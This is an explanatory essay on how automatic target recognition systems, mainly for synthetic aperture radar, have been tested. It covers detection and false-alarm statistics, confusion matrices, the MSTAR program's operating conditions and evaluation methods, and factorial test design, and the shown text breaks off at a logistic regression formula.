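# Testing Automatic Target Recognition: The Military Record and What It Implies for Assuring AI

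## What automatic target recognition is and how its performance is measured

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes. The data are usually images from an infrared camera, a television camera, a laser radar or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR builds a detailed picture of the ground by combining the echoes it receives along an aircraft's flight path. The objects are mostly vehicles, ships and aircraft. Most working systems do what engineers call aided recognition, in which a person makes the final decision. Schachter (2020), in the engineering textbook *Automatic target recognition*, wrote that humans still made that decision and chose how to act on it. The software mainly spares them from watching more imagery than anyone can without tiring.

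The task is hard because targets and their surroundings vary widely. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) uses the example of a tank in an infrared image. The tank can be hotter or colder than the ground behind it. Its apparent shape depends on the viewing angle and the direction of its turret. The background may be a meadow, a treeline or a town. Engineers use "clutter" to mean everything in the data other than the target and its shadow. An "operating condition" is anything about the target, sensor or surroundings that can change how the target appears.

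Radar operators in the Second World War learned to tell bombers from fighters by listening to the returned signal as sound. *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) dates research on radar target recognition to the 1950s. In the 1980s and 1990s, most of this research was applied statistics. Engineers measured features of known targets, stored them in a library and matched new data against it. These systems did poorly in practice because real vehicles were seldom in the standard state that the library recorded. Model-based systems, which came next, predict how a given vehicle would look in a given position and compare the prediction with the image.

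Dudgeon and Lacoss's 1993 list already included neural networks, which learn from labeled examples. The two engineers, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, thought the main challenge would be getting networks to perform well across the whole range of targets and backgrounds with limited training data. Networks have since become far larger and now learn the features and the classes together. He et al. report that they generalize fairly well but that noise and deception can still cause errors in some settings. A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is unrelated to the object itself. Data remain scarce because collecting them requires renting foreign military vehicles and flying aircraft over them. Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) found in a survey of the field that most published work on recognizing ground targets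 in SAR images uses a single public dataset, MSTAR.

### From bright pixels to a named vehicle

Most ATR systems are pipelines. A test that needs little computation runs over the whole image and discards nearly all of it, and tests that need more computation run on what is left. A SAR system that Lincoln Laboratory built in the early 1990s is a useful example because *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes every stage and gives numbers for each.

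The pipeline starts with a search for bright pixels. The software takes each cell of the image, one meter on a side, and compares its brightness with that of 80 cells in a square ring around it. A gap between the cell and the ring keeps the vehicle's own pixels out of the comparison. The cell passes if

$$\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma} > K$$

where $X$ is the brightness of the cell, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ring, and $K$ is a threshold that the engineers choose. In words, a cell passes if it stands more than $K$ standard deviations above its neighbors.

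One vehicle usually produces several passing cells, so the software clusters those that lie within a vehicle-sized area. It then cuts out a 120-foot square of the full-resolution image around each cluster. A small image cut out around one object is called an image chip.

The next stage rejects natural clutter. The software slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over the chip until it holds as much energy as possible, which gives the object's position and orientation. It then measures how much the brightness varies, how the brightest points are arranged, and what share of the total power comes from the brightest 5 percent of points. A few very bright points return much of the power from a vehicle, while the power from a tree is spread more evenly. This stage rejects most trees and bushes but passes most buildings and bridges.

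Classification is the last stage. The Lincoln system correlated each remaining chip with stored templates of a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer, and labeled it as the best match. Other classifiers reduce the chip to a list of numerical features and find the nearest list in the library. Model-based classifiers match parts, such as the gun, turret and hull, and the relations between them, which should in principle work better on a partly hidden vehicle.

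If no template reached a correlation of 0.7, the Lincoln system labeled the chip as clutter. Some such option is essential, because a classifier that must choose among three vehicles will label a garden shed as one of them. Many designs have a separate label for "other" or "unknown". A score cutoff is a crude way to assign that label, because it will accept a civilian truck that resembles a carrier and may reject a real tank under a net.

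Novak and colleagues ran the system on 5 square kilometers of clutter, 177 targets in the open and 162 under radar camouflage:

| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Share of uncamouflaged targets kept | Share of camouflaged targets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-pixel search | 30 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Clutter rejection | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Classification | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The perfect scores are almost uninformative because the engineers had trained the system on those same uncamouflaged targets and set the thresholds so that it would find all of them. The camouflaged column shows the real test, in which the system missed three targets in ten. The final false-alarm rate of 0.3 per square kilometer is also weak evidence, since over 5 square kilometers it amounts to only one or two false alarms.

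### Why a few degrees matter to a radar

The Lincoln classifier needed 72 templates for each vehicle, one for every five degrees of a full turn. A radar image of a tank can change a great deal when the tank turns five degrees, while a photograph barely changes.

Part of the reason is that a few points reflect so much of the power. A flat plate reflects strongly back to the radar only when it faces the radar almost squarely, so a small turn can make one bright point disappear and another appear. As the vehicle turns, some of its parts also block others from the radar's view.

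The rest is due to interference. Suppose a radar has a wavelength of 3 centimeters, and two reflecting points on a hull are 25 centimeters apart, side by side from the radar's position and close enough to share a pixel. Turning the vehicle by 1.7 degrees moves one point about 0.75 centimeters closer to the radar relative to the other. Because the signal travels out and back, the path difference changes by 1.5 centimeters, or half a wavelength, so echoes that had reinforced each other now cancel and the bright pixel goes dark.

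The depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks down, matters for the same reasons. In the same 1993 issue of The Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Verbout, Irving and Hanes found that a template classifier did surprisingly badly on some target types because the radar geometry of the new image differed from that of the best-matching template. To fix this, they generated reference images from a model of the target.

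### Levels of decision

"The system recognized the target" can mean several things. Engineers commonly distinguish four levels, each more specific than the one before:

- Detection: something here deserves a closer look.
- Classification: it is, say, a tracked vehicle.
- Recognition: it is a tank.
- Identification: it is a T-72.

Dudgeon and Lacoss complained in 1993 that people used these terms inconsistently, and "classification" can also mean assigning labels in general. Schachter's chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, describes a program for telling friendly from hostile people on foot. There, "identifying" a person meant establishing that the person carried a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, it might mean establishing the person's name. A claimed identification rate is hard to interpret without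 the program's definition of "identification".

A system can also stop partway down. It may have enough evidence to report a tank and too little to report which tank.

### The basic measures

The probability of detection is the share of targets present that the system reports:

$$P_d = \frac{\text{targets correctly detected}}{\text{targets present}}$$

A detection rate means little by itself, since a system that reports a target at every pixel scores 100 percent. It has to be reported with a false-alarm rate, the number of wrong reports per unit of area, time or non-target objects examined. Both the choice of unit and the scoring rules affect the results. Schachter points out that one rock in a video can set off 30 false alarms a second, and testers have to decide whether that counts as one error or many. They also have to decide whether reporting a civilian truck is an error when the military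 version of the same truck is on the target list. The "true" labels used for scoring are often an image analyst's opinion.

Both measures depend on the threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that in the bright-pixel test above, readings from open ground follow a bell curve and readings from a vehicle average four standard deviations higher, with the same spread. A square kilometer holds a million one-meter cells.

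| Threshold $K$ | Vehicle cells that pass | Ground cells that pass, per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 22,750 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 1,350 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes nearly all of the false cells but also half of the real ones. The right setting depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on how many false alarms the later stages can remove. In real high-resolution radar images, however, brightness usually does not follow a bell curve, so a fixed $K$ does not guarantee a fixed false-alarm rate.

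The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm for every possible threshold. If one detector's curve lies above another's throughout, the first detector is better on the test set used. Schachter stresses that the curve describes only that test set, and that the same threshold may perform differently on new data.

For naming objects, the standard tool is the confusion matrix. Each row is a true class, each column is a reported class, and the cells hold counts or percentages. This is the one Novak and colleagues published for the camouflaged targets and man-made clutter that reached their classifier:

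| True class | Reported as tank | Reported as carrier | Reported as howitzer | Reported as clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Carrier | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Howitzer | 0% | 13% | 71% | 16% |
| Clutter | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |

"Carrier" is the system's least trustworthy answer, because every kind of mistaken vehicle report ended up in that column, even though the carrier looks like the best class when you read along the rows. If 10 carriers and 100 pieces of clutter reached this classifier, it would label about 10 real carriers and 14 pieces of clutter as carriers.

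The overall share of correct answers doesn't show this, and it also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. With equal numbers of the three vehicles, the matrix gives 85 percent correct. If eight in ten were howitzers and the rest were split evenly between tanks and carriers, the same classifier would score 75 percent.

### Why most reports can be false

A hypothetical detector finds 95 percent of targets and produces 0.3 false alarms per square kilometer, the Lincoln system's final rate. If an aircraft uses it to search 1,000 square kilometers that hold 20 target vehicles, the detector reports 19 of the vehicles and produces 300 false alarms. Of the 319 reports, 19 are correct, or 6 percent.

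Finding all 20 vehicles instead of 19 would raise the share of true reports only from 6.0 to 6.3 percent. To make half of the reports true, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 300 to 19. If the 20 vehicles were all parked within 20 square kilometers and the aircraft searched only there, the same detector would give 19 true reports and 6 false ones, so 76 percent of its reports would be right.

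The general formula, with $\rho$ for the number of targets per square kilometer and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, is

$$\text{share of reports that are true} = \frac{P_d\,\rho}{P_d\,\rho + F}$$

The two searches used the same detector but differed in the density of targets, which no laboratory measurement of the detector includes. An operator who takes "95 percent" as the chance that a given report is real will be badly wrong in the first search.

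Confidence scores can also mislead when targets are rarer in the field than in the training data. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 reports with a score of 0.8 are correct. Testers can check this by grouping reports by score and counting how many in each group are correct. Schachter notes that such scores often rest on the assumption that all classes are equally common. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of vehicle and clutter chips, and a score of 0.8 was accurate on that mix. The score then means the odds are 4 to 1 that a chip shows a vehicle. If only one chip in 100 shows a vehicle in the field, the odds for a chip with the same score fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 0.04. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new mix, but in wartime they may not.

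### What a clean test record proves

In another hypothetical case, a recognizer completes 60 trials without a failure. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 60 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The largest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5 percent or more is 4.9 percent, so with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is no higher than that.

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound $p$ on the failure rate satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, taking logarithms gives $p \approx 3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing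 that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

The derivation multiplies the same $(1-p)$ by itself $n$ times, so it assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure rate is the same in each. Sixty passes over one parked tank on one afternoon are not independent trials. If all 60 took place over open desert by day, the 5 percent bound applies only to those conditions. In the Lincoln results, the system missed none of the 177 uncamouflaged targets. The rule would give a miss rate below 1.7 percent, which is generous because the engineers had tuned the system on those targets, but the miss rate under camouflage was 30 percent.

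The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, with area in place of trials. To show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.001 per square kilometer, testers would have to run it over about 3,000 square kilometers without one false alarm, and they would have to know what was on all of that ground. Schachter estimates that testing for this rate would take a larger area, nearly the size of Connecticut, which he considers infeasible.

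When some trials do fail, engineers usually put a confidence interval around the measured rate. For 90 correct answers out of 100, the standard formula gives 84 to 96 percent. Small samples can favor the seller. An acceptance test described by He and colleagues presumes that the system meets the contract unless the data show otherwise. Suppose the contract requires 90 percent and the system gets 25 of 30 right, or 83 percent. The shortfall is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the system passes. If it gets 250 of 300 right, also 83 percent, it clearly fails. A buyer who wants proof that the system is good enough has to presume that it falls short unless the data show otherwise, and pay for more trials.

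### Kinds of testing, and assurance

Armed forces distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check technical specifications. Operational testing puts the system in front of typical users in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. For example, a developmental test might establish that an infrared recognizer detects 90 percent of trucks at five kilometers. An operational test would have an ordinary crew use it on a mission, under time pressure, with vibration and dead insects on the sensor window (the insects are Schachter's example of what test data leave out). A recognizer that meets its specification can still fail the operational test, for instance because it gives so many false alarms that the crew stops looking at the display.

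Schachter writes that developers normally test their own systems in published papers, whereas a decision to deploy normally rests on independent evaluation, blind laboratory tests and field tests. In a blind test, the evaluator uses sequestered data, which is withheld from the developers so that they cannot tune their systems to it. Evaluators also distinguish standard operating conditions, which are close to those of the training data, from extended operating conditions, which differ from those of the training data in a stated way.

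Assurance is broader than either kind of testing. It means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will perform acceptably in a stated use. Test results are part of that evidence. Design analysis, service records and limits on where the system may operate can also contribute. Assurance depends heavily on the stated use. A recognizer with hundreds of successful trials over desert may have good assurance for desert and none for forest, so its owner can either test it in forests or keep it out of them.

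## The MSTAR program, 1995–1999: testing by distance from the training conditions

Testing a recognizer under every condition it may meet is impractical. In the mid-1990s, the US program Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) designed its tests around this problem. Its engineers wanted software that could identify ground vehicles in SAR images even when a vehicle was partly hidden, had its turret turned or carried unfamiliar equipment. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), funded the program, and Wright Laboratory in Ohio, which soon became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), managed it.

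### The radar images

Sandia National Laboratories flew its radar over vehicles parked near Huntsville, Alabama. *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023) dates the first collection to September 1995 and the second to November 1996. The team had placed the vehicles itself, so the labels did not depend on an analyst's interpretation of the images.

*Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022) gives the radar's frequency as 9.60 gigahertz, which means a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters. The bandwidth, or spread of transmitted frequencies, was 0.591 gigahertz. It limits how finely the radar can separate points at different distances. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, give the limit as

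$$\Delta r \approx \frac{c}{2B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the bandwidth. For this radar the limit is 25 centimeters. Image processing usually blurs the result a little, and the published resolution is 30 centimeters. A hull 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide then covers about 260 resolution cells. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, put the usual minimum for template matching at 50 to 100 pixels on the target, so the images were sharp enough. The difficulty lay in how much they varied.

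AFRL and DARPA released part of the data in the late 1990s. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) counts more than 8,000 target images in the release, taken at depression angles of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees. The images show ten types of vehicle, including two tanks, four armored carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 carrier each have three variants.

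The release also has 100 larger images of clutter, each 1,700 by 1,400 pixels. If a pixel covers 30 centimeters of ground, together they show about 21 square kilometers. If a detector searched all of it without a false alarm, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 0.14 per square kilometer, by the rule of three. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometers would produce about 140 false alarms.

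In the usual experiment on the public data, researchers train a classifier on 3,671 chips taken at 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Because the angle changes by only two degrees, this is a test under standard operating conditions. The test may be even easier than the small change in angle would make it, because the background can help the classifier identify the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines this effect. Testing the same classifier at 30 or 45 degrees would put it under extended operating conditions. The two terms describe the gap between training and test, so an image taken at 45 degrees is "extended" only for a system whose developers had no similar images.

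### Predicting the image from the vehicle's shape

The Lincoln Laboratory system of 1993 stored 72 templates per vehicle to cover its headings. To also cover 24 turret positions, four depression angles and every combination of five removable pieces of equipment, the system would have needed 72 × 24 × 4 × 32 templates, or about 221,000, for one type of tank.

MSTAR's engineers chose to store a geometric model of each vehicle and to compute its radar appearance when needed. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, list six modules: focus of attention, indexing, search, predict, extract and match. In outline, they work as follows:

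1. Focus of attention finds the parts of a large image that may contain a vehicle and cuts them out as chips.
2. Indexing produces a list of candidate vehicles and positions for each chip.
3. Search selects a hypothesis, such as a T-72 heading northeast with its turret turned 30 degrees to the left.
4. Predict computes the features that such a tank should produce in the image, such as the positions of its brightest points.
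5. Extract measures the same features in the real chip.
6. Match scores the agreement. Search then changes the hypothesis and repeats the comparison, for instance with the turret at 40 degrees.

Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, called this a hypothesize-and-test method and placed the last four modules at the center of the design. The loop computes only the combinations that look promising for each chip, so the system doesn't have to store 221,000 templates.

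The expected advantage was that the system could recognize a vehicle in a state that no radar had imaged. Keydel, Lee and Moore argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that engineers can adjust a predictive model to a new scenario without retraining the algorithm, whereas a system that matches against measured examples can handle only the scenarios in its database.

This argument shifts the burden from the data to the accuracy of the model. Simulating a rotated turret helps only if the predicted echoes resemble the real ones. El-Darymli and colleagues reviewed model-based systems two decades later and found that most prediction software left out the ground, the vehicle's shadow or the interference between nearby reflectors. They also doubted that the software, which approximates a vehicle with flat facets, was accurate for complex objects at high resolution. A missing fuel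 drum or a slightly wrong plate angle in the model can move or remove a bright point in the predicted image.

### What the extended operating conditions do to an image

Keydel and colleagues listed the conditions MSTAR would test: any heading over a range of depression angles, changes in squint angle, moved parts, different equipment, partial concealment, overlap with nearby objects, and differences between vehicles of the same type.

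The depression angle affects which surfaces face the radar and what shadow an object casts. On flat ground, an object of height $h$ seen at depression angle $\theta$ casts a radar shadow of length $h/\tan\theta$. Tall objects also appear to lean toward the radar, an effect called layover, because a radar places echoes by distance and the top of a tall object is closer to the aircraft than its base is. On a map of the ground, the top shifts toward the radar by $h\tan\theta$.

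| Depression angle | Shadow of a tank 2.2 m high | Apparent lean of a tree 10 m high |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8.2 m | 2.7 m |
| 17° | 7.2 m | 3.1 m |
| 30° | 3.8 m | 5.8 m |
| 45° | 2.2 m | 10.0 m |

The tank's shadow is one meter longer at 15 degrees than at 17, a difference of about three resolution cells. At 45 degrees, the shadow is less than a third as long as at 17, so a classifier that relies on its outline has to recognize a quite different shape.

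Trees can hide a vehicle from radar in two ways. A tree between the radar and the vehicle blocks the beam, so some of the vehicle's bright points disappear from the image. A tree just behind the vehicle doesn't block the beam, but its upper branches appear on top of the vehicle in the image, and their echoes mix with the vehicle's. At a depression angle of 30 degrees, a 10-meter tree can do this from up to 5.8 meters behind the vehicle.

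The squint angle is how far ahead of or behind the perpendicular to its flight path the radar looks. Shadows fall along the line of sight, while tall points lean at right angles to the flight path regardless of squint. These two directions line up only when the radar looks straight out to the side. Otherwise, the vehicle's outline and shadow meet at an unfamiliar angle.

Changes to the vehicle itself are harder to list. Turning the turret swings its flat plates toward or away from the radar and may cover parts of the hull. An open hatch adds a surface, and sometimes a corner that reflects strongly. Dudgeon mentions fuel drums, towing cables, toolboxes and shovels on the T-72, and trucks that may be empty or loaded, with or without a canvas roof. Two tanks of the same type can also differ in small ways not listed in any manual, such as dents. An enemy may make some of these changes on purpose,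 such as adding camouflage nets that scatter radar.

Even differences between vehicles of one type can be large. Worrell, Parker and Bryant reported in 1997 that some types varied enough from vehicle to vehicle to make recognition difficult. They worked with classifiers that choose the template with the smallest mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - t_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the chip, $t_i$ is its brightness in the template, and $N$ is the number of pixels. This score punishes small displacements heavily. If a point of brightness $a$ disappears from an otherwise dark area, it adds $a^2$ to the sum. If it moves over by one pixel, it adds $2a^2$, because the chip now disagrees with the template in two places. A fuel drum mounted slightly farther back can therefore cost more than a missing drum. Worrell and colleagues found that mixture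 templates, which combine several examples, helped both to name the vehicle and to estimate its heading.

### Testing the parts

Before they could test the whole system, MSTAR's evaluators had to decide what counted as a good component. In their 1995 report, Ross and colleagues divided everything that shapes an image into three groups:

- Class factors are what the software is trying to determine, such as the type of vehicle and its heading.
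- Known factors affect the image, but the system has their values already. The depression angle is one, since the aircraft can report it.
- Noise factors are unknown, and the software does not try to determine them. Examples are dents and electronic noise in the receiver.

They measured a feature's sensitivity to a factor as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{change in the feature}}{\text{change in the factor}}$$

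A good feature varies a lot with the class factors, very little with the noise factors, and predictably with the known factors. It must also be measurable. A vehicle's exact length would separate many types, but according to the report, a length with an error of 20 feet either way separates very few.

The grouping can change during a single search. At the start, the software only needs to tell a tank from a truck, and a feature that reacts to small turns of the turret is a nuisance. Once it has settled on a tank, the same feature helps it find the turret's position. Testing the feature by itself would give a misleading result unless the evaluator specified the stage of the search.

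The evaluators also planned to check the confidence that the software attached to its measurements. For a numerical feature such as heading, the software was to give an interval and a probability that the true value lay inside it:

$$P(|\hat{x}-x| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimate, $x$ is the true value, $\varepsilon$ is half the width of the interval and $1-\delta$ is the stated confidence. Ross and colleagues gave the example of 1,000 chips, each with a stated confidence of 99 percent. If the true heading falls inside the interval 98.7 percent of the time, the confidence is accurate, because chance would produce a shortfall of about 0.3 points in 1,000 independent trials. They proposed a similar check for labels. These calibration tests apply equally to software that uses geometric models and software that uses a neural network.

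### Accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility

A single recognition rate would not have shown how well a system handled images unlike its training images, which is what MSTAR's engineers most wanted to measure. If all the test images resembled the training images, a template system could do as well as a model-based one with a fraction of the effort. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) proposed four measures of performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. These were meant to make evaluators state how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions that the developers have modeled.

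To see how the four differ, suppose the developers have radar images of a T-72 with its turret facing forward. Their geometric model has a turret that can rotate but does not include camouflage nets.

- Accuracy is performance under conditions that the training data cover. The evaluator tests on new images of the tank with its turret forward.
- Extensibility is performance under conditions that are missing from the training data but present in the model. The evaluator turns the turret.
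- Robustness is performance under conditions missing from both. The evaluator puts the tank under a net.
- Utility is performance under the conditions of the intended mission, in the proportions in which they occur there, whatever the developers trained on or modeled.

The same test images can measure different things for different systems. Images of a target with its turret turned measure extensibility for the model-based system, but robustness for a template system whose developers have only examples with the turret facing forward and no model of the turret. An evaluator therefore has to know which examples and models the developers used before interpreting the score.

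Some invented numbers show how the choice of measure can change the ranking:

| Test condition | Template system, correct | Model-based system, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Turret forward | 95% | 92% |
| Turret turned | 60% | 85% |
| Under a net | 50% | 50% |

If 50 percent of the tanks on a mission have their turrets forward, 30 percent have them turned, and 20 percent are under nets, the model-based system identifies 81.5 percent correctly and the template system 75.5 percent. On a parade ground where the shares are 90, 8 and 2 percent, the template system does slightly better, with 91.3 percent correct against 90.6. An evaluator can measure the first three properties with a planned set of images, but measuring utility requires forecasting where the system will fly and what the enemy will do there.

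It also depends on the people who use the output. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a system in which image analysts reviewed what the algorithms found. An extra false alarm in such a system takes up analysts' time, which a recognition rate does not measure.

### The cost of adding a vehicle

Besides its four measures of performance, the 1997 paper listed three measures of the resources a system needs: efficiency, scalability and synthetic trainability. Efficiency concerns the computing time and memory that recognition takes. This was a concern because the system computed its predictions while it searched, and the 1995 plan had each feature module estimate its running time so that the search could avoid slow features.

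Scalability concerns what happens as the list of targets grows. A template system with 72 templates per vehicle needs 216 for three vehicles and 1,440 for twenty. The number of pairs of vehicles it could confuse grows faster, from 3 to 190. A high score on three vehicles is therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform on twenty, even if the images are equally clear.

Synthetic trainability is the degree to which engineers can build the system from simulated images. It matters most for vehicles that they cannot obtain and image themselves. A system that needs real images of each new target from all sides may be useless against a vehicle that an enemy introduced last month.

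In 1995, Ross and colleagues had already proposed measuring how hard the software was to modify. Evaluators would count the changes required for a new target, sensor or mission, measure the labor, data and computing time they took, and then check the quality of the result. Two systems with the same recognition rate could score very differently if engineers had to retune dozens of parameters by hand in only one of them.

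### Independence and withheld data

Contractors in the program evaluated their own work, and the government also ran independent evaluations. Wright Laboratory had separate teams for developing algorithms and evaluating performance. Under the 1995 plan, the evaluation team would do spot checks, fill gaps, resolve conflicting results and run the tests that most needed independence. The evaluators would probably examine the contractors' analysis of which features to use rather than repeat it.

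They did plan to install the contractors' software on the government's computers. They would try every option, look for crashes, feed it strange data and see whether they could reproduce the contractors' test results. This can catch a result that depends on one engineer's machine or on an undocumented setting.

The separation between evaluators and developers was limited because Wright Laboratory managed the program, belonged to the group that developed the features, and evaluated the result. The evaluators were independent of the contractors and organized separately from the laboratory's own developers, but they worked for an institution with a stake in the program's success. In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, Ross and Mossing (1999) looked back on three years of regular evaluations and wrote that understanding of the critical aspects of independence had improved within the program.

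According to Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, evaluators of the time commonly treated an algorithm as a black box, giving it images and tallying its answers. They usually changed one condition at a time, which Higdon criticized because it misses the effect of conditions that occur together.

The protection that sequestered data give depends on what the evaluator withholds. If an evaluator withholds every second image from a full turn around one tank, the developers still have images of the same tank, on the same ground, from a degree or two away. A high score would then show little beyond accuracy on images much like the training images. Withholding a whole vehicle, a turret position or a site makes the test much harder.

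Repeated testing weakens the protection. Even if developers never see the withheld images, they learn from each evaluation report which conditions caused trouble, and they will work on those. After several rounds, every developer's model may account for a condition that once tested robustness. Evaluators can respond by collecting new data or adding new conditions, but both are expensive because the targets are tanks.

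Government evaluators later assembled standard packages called problem sets. Developers received data for building and testing their systems, and the government sequestered a portion for its own assessment. The MSTAR public release cannot serve as a blind test. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key academic benchmark of the past three decades, so researchers have had years to adjust their methods to its test images.

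### The public results

In 1998, Mossing and Ross published an evaluation of how sensitive recognition algorithms were to MSTAR's extended operating conditions. Their paper is one of more than 100 entries in AFRL's list *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), which the laboratory compiled in October 2003. Most entries concern single components, such as classifiers, image filters and methods for estimating a vehicle's heading. One entry, a 2000 paper by Hopper, uses data from a major MSTAR demonstration to show how to draw confidence regions around points on a ROC curve.

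Scores for the complete six-module system are much harder to find in public than descriptions of its parts and the test methods. Outside readers therefore have to judge the model-based design mostly by the argument that a model can cover conditions missing from the data. MSTAR's lasting public contribution was a way to test that argument, along with a set of images covering part of the range of conditions.

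Keydel and colleagues wrote that the program had designed its extended conditions to reflect real battlefields. A list of conditions still differs greatly from a battlefield, where a tank may have a turned turret, extra fuel drums and a tree over its hull all at once, and its crew is trying to hide it. Dudgeon warned in 1998 that running algorithms over large datasets may give little insight into situations the data do not represent. More data helps, but the number of combinations of conditions grows faster than any program of flights can cover.

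As a remedy, Dudgeon proposed developing mathematical models that predict the limits of recognition from the properties of the targets, sensor and background. If two vehicles look identical to a given radar, for example, no algorithm can separate them, and the money would be better spent on another sensor. Such models need assumptions too, and Dudgeon noted that convenient ones, such as bell-curve distributions and independent sources of information, are not always accurate enough. The report recommended a standard series of recognition problems, each including the one before and adding difficulty, so that researchers could check their predictions as they moved away from the simple case.

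## Air Force evaluations around 2000: choosing which combinations of conditions to test

No program could collect images of every combination of conditions, so evaluators had to choose which combinations to test. In 2001 James Higdon, an Air Force captain, wrote a master's thesis on this choice at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Timothy Ross, who had helped design MSTAR's test methods, sponsored it.

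Higdon found three faults in how the Air Force compared recognition algorithms. Testers varied only one factor at a time, recorded too little about each image, and analyzed the results with unsuitable statistical methods.

A typical data collection began with a T-72 on grass with its turret forward. The team imaged the tank from many directions, turned the turret 30 degrees and imaged the tank again. They then put the turret back before changing anything else, so they seldom or never imaged a tank with both a turned turret and a net. The ATR Working Group, which wrote guidelines for US testers, had argued in 1990 that testing combinations of conditions was more efficient, especially when images are expensive.

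Image records often gave only the target's type, its state and the general surroundings, and left out the direction from which the radar viewed it. If an algorithm does worse when the radar views a tank from one corner, an analysis that omits viewing direction treats the resulting variation as random noise. This makes a real difference between two algorithms harder to detect.

The usual formula for confidence intervals fails when the detection rate is near 100 percent. For 39 detections in 40 images, it gives a range of 93 to 102 percent. Apart from calculating these intervals, analysts mostly read through tables and graphs, which Higdon thought would be hopeless in a test with 20 targets and 50 factors.

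### Four conditions or eight

The thesis gives an example with three factors: a turned turret, camouflage, and a revetment, which is a protective bank that hides part of the vehicle. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A full factorial design tests all eight, while a fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset, such as the four in a half fraction.

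| Condition | One at a time | Full factorial | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Camouflage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revetment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turret and camouflage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turret and revetment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camouflage and revetment | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three | No | Yes | No |

With 40 images for each of four conditions, the half fraction and the one-at-a-time design both use 160 images, but the half fraction estimates effects more precisely. The one-at-a-time design estimates the effect of a revetment by comparing 40 images with one and 40 without. Two of the half fraction's four conditions include a revetment, so the comparison uses 80 images with one and 80 without. This cuts the random error in the comparison by about 30 percent.

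### A loss that appears only in combination

Higdon invented detection probabilities for two algorithms. Algorithm 1 detects 90 percent of targets when none of the three factors is present, and 85 percent with either camouflage alone or a revetment alone. For a camouflaged tank behind a revetment, the detection rate is 54 percent. A tester who had only the results for no factors and single factors might expect 80 percent, by subtracting five points for each factor.

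Suppose an algorithm must detect six of a tank's ten bright points to recognize it. A net that hides three of them leaves seven visible, and so does an earth bank that hides three others, but together they leave only four, too few for recognition.

Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on whether the other is present. Higdon recommended analyzing the results with logistic regression, which can include interactions. For two factors, the model is

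$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_{12}x_1x_2$$

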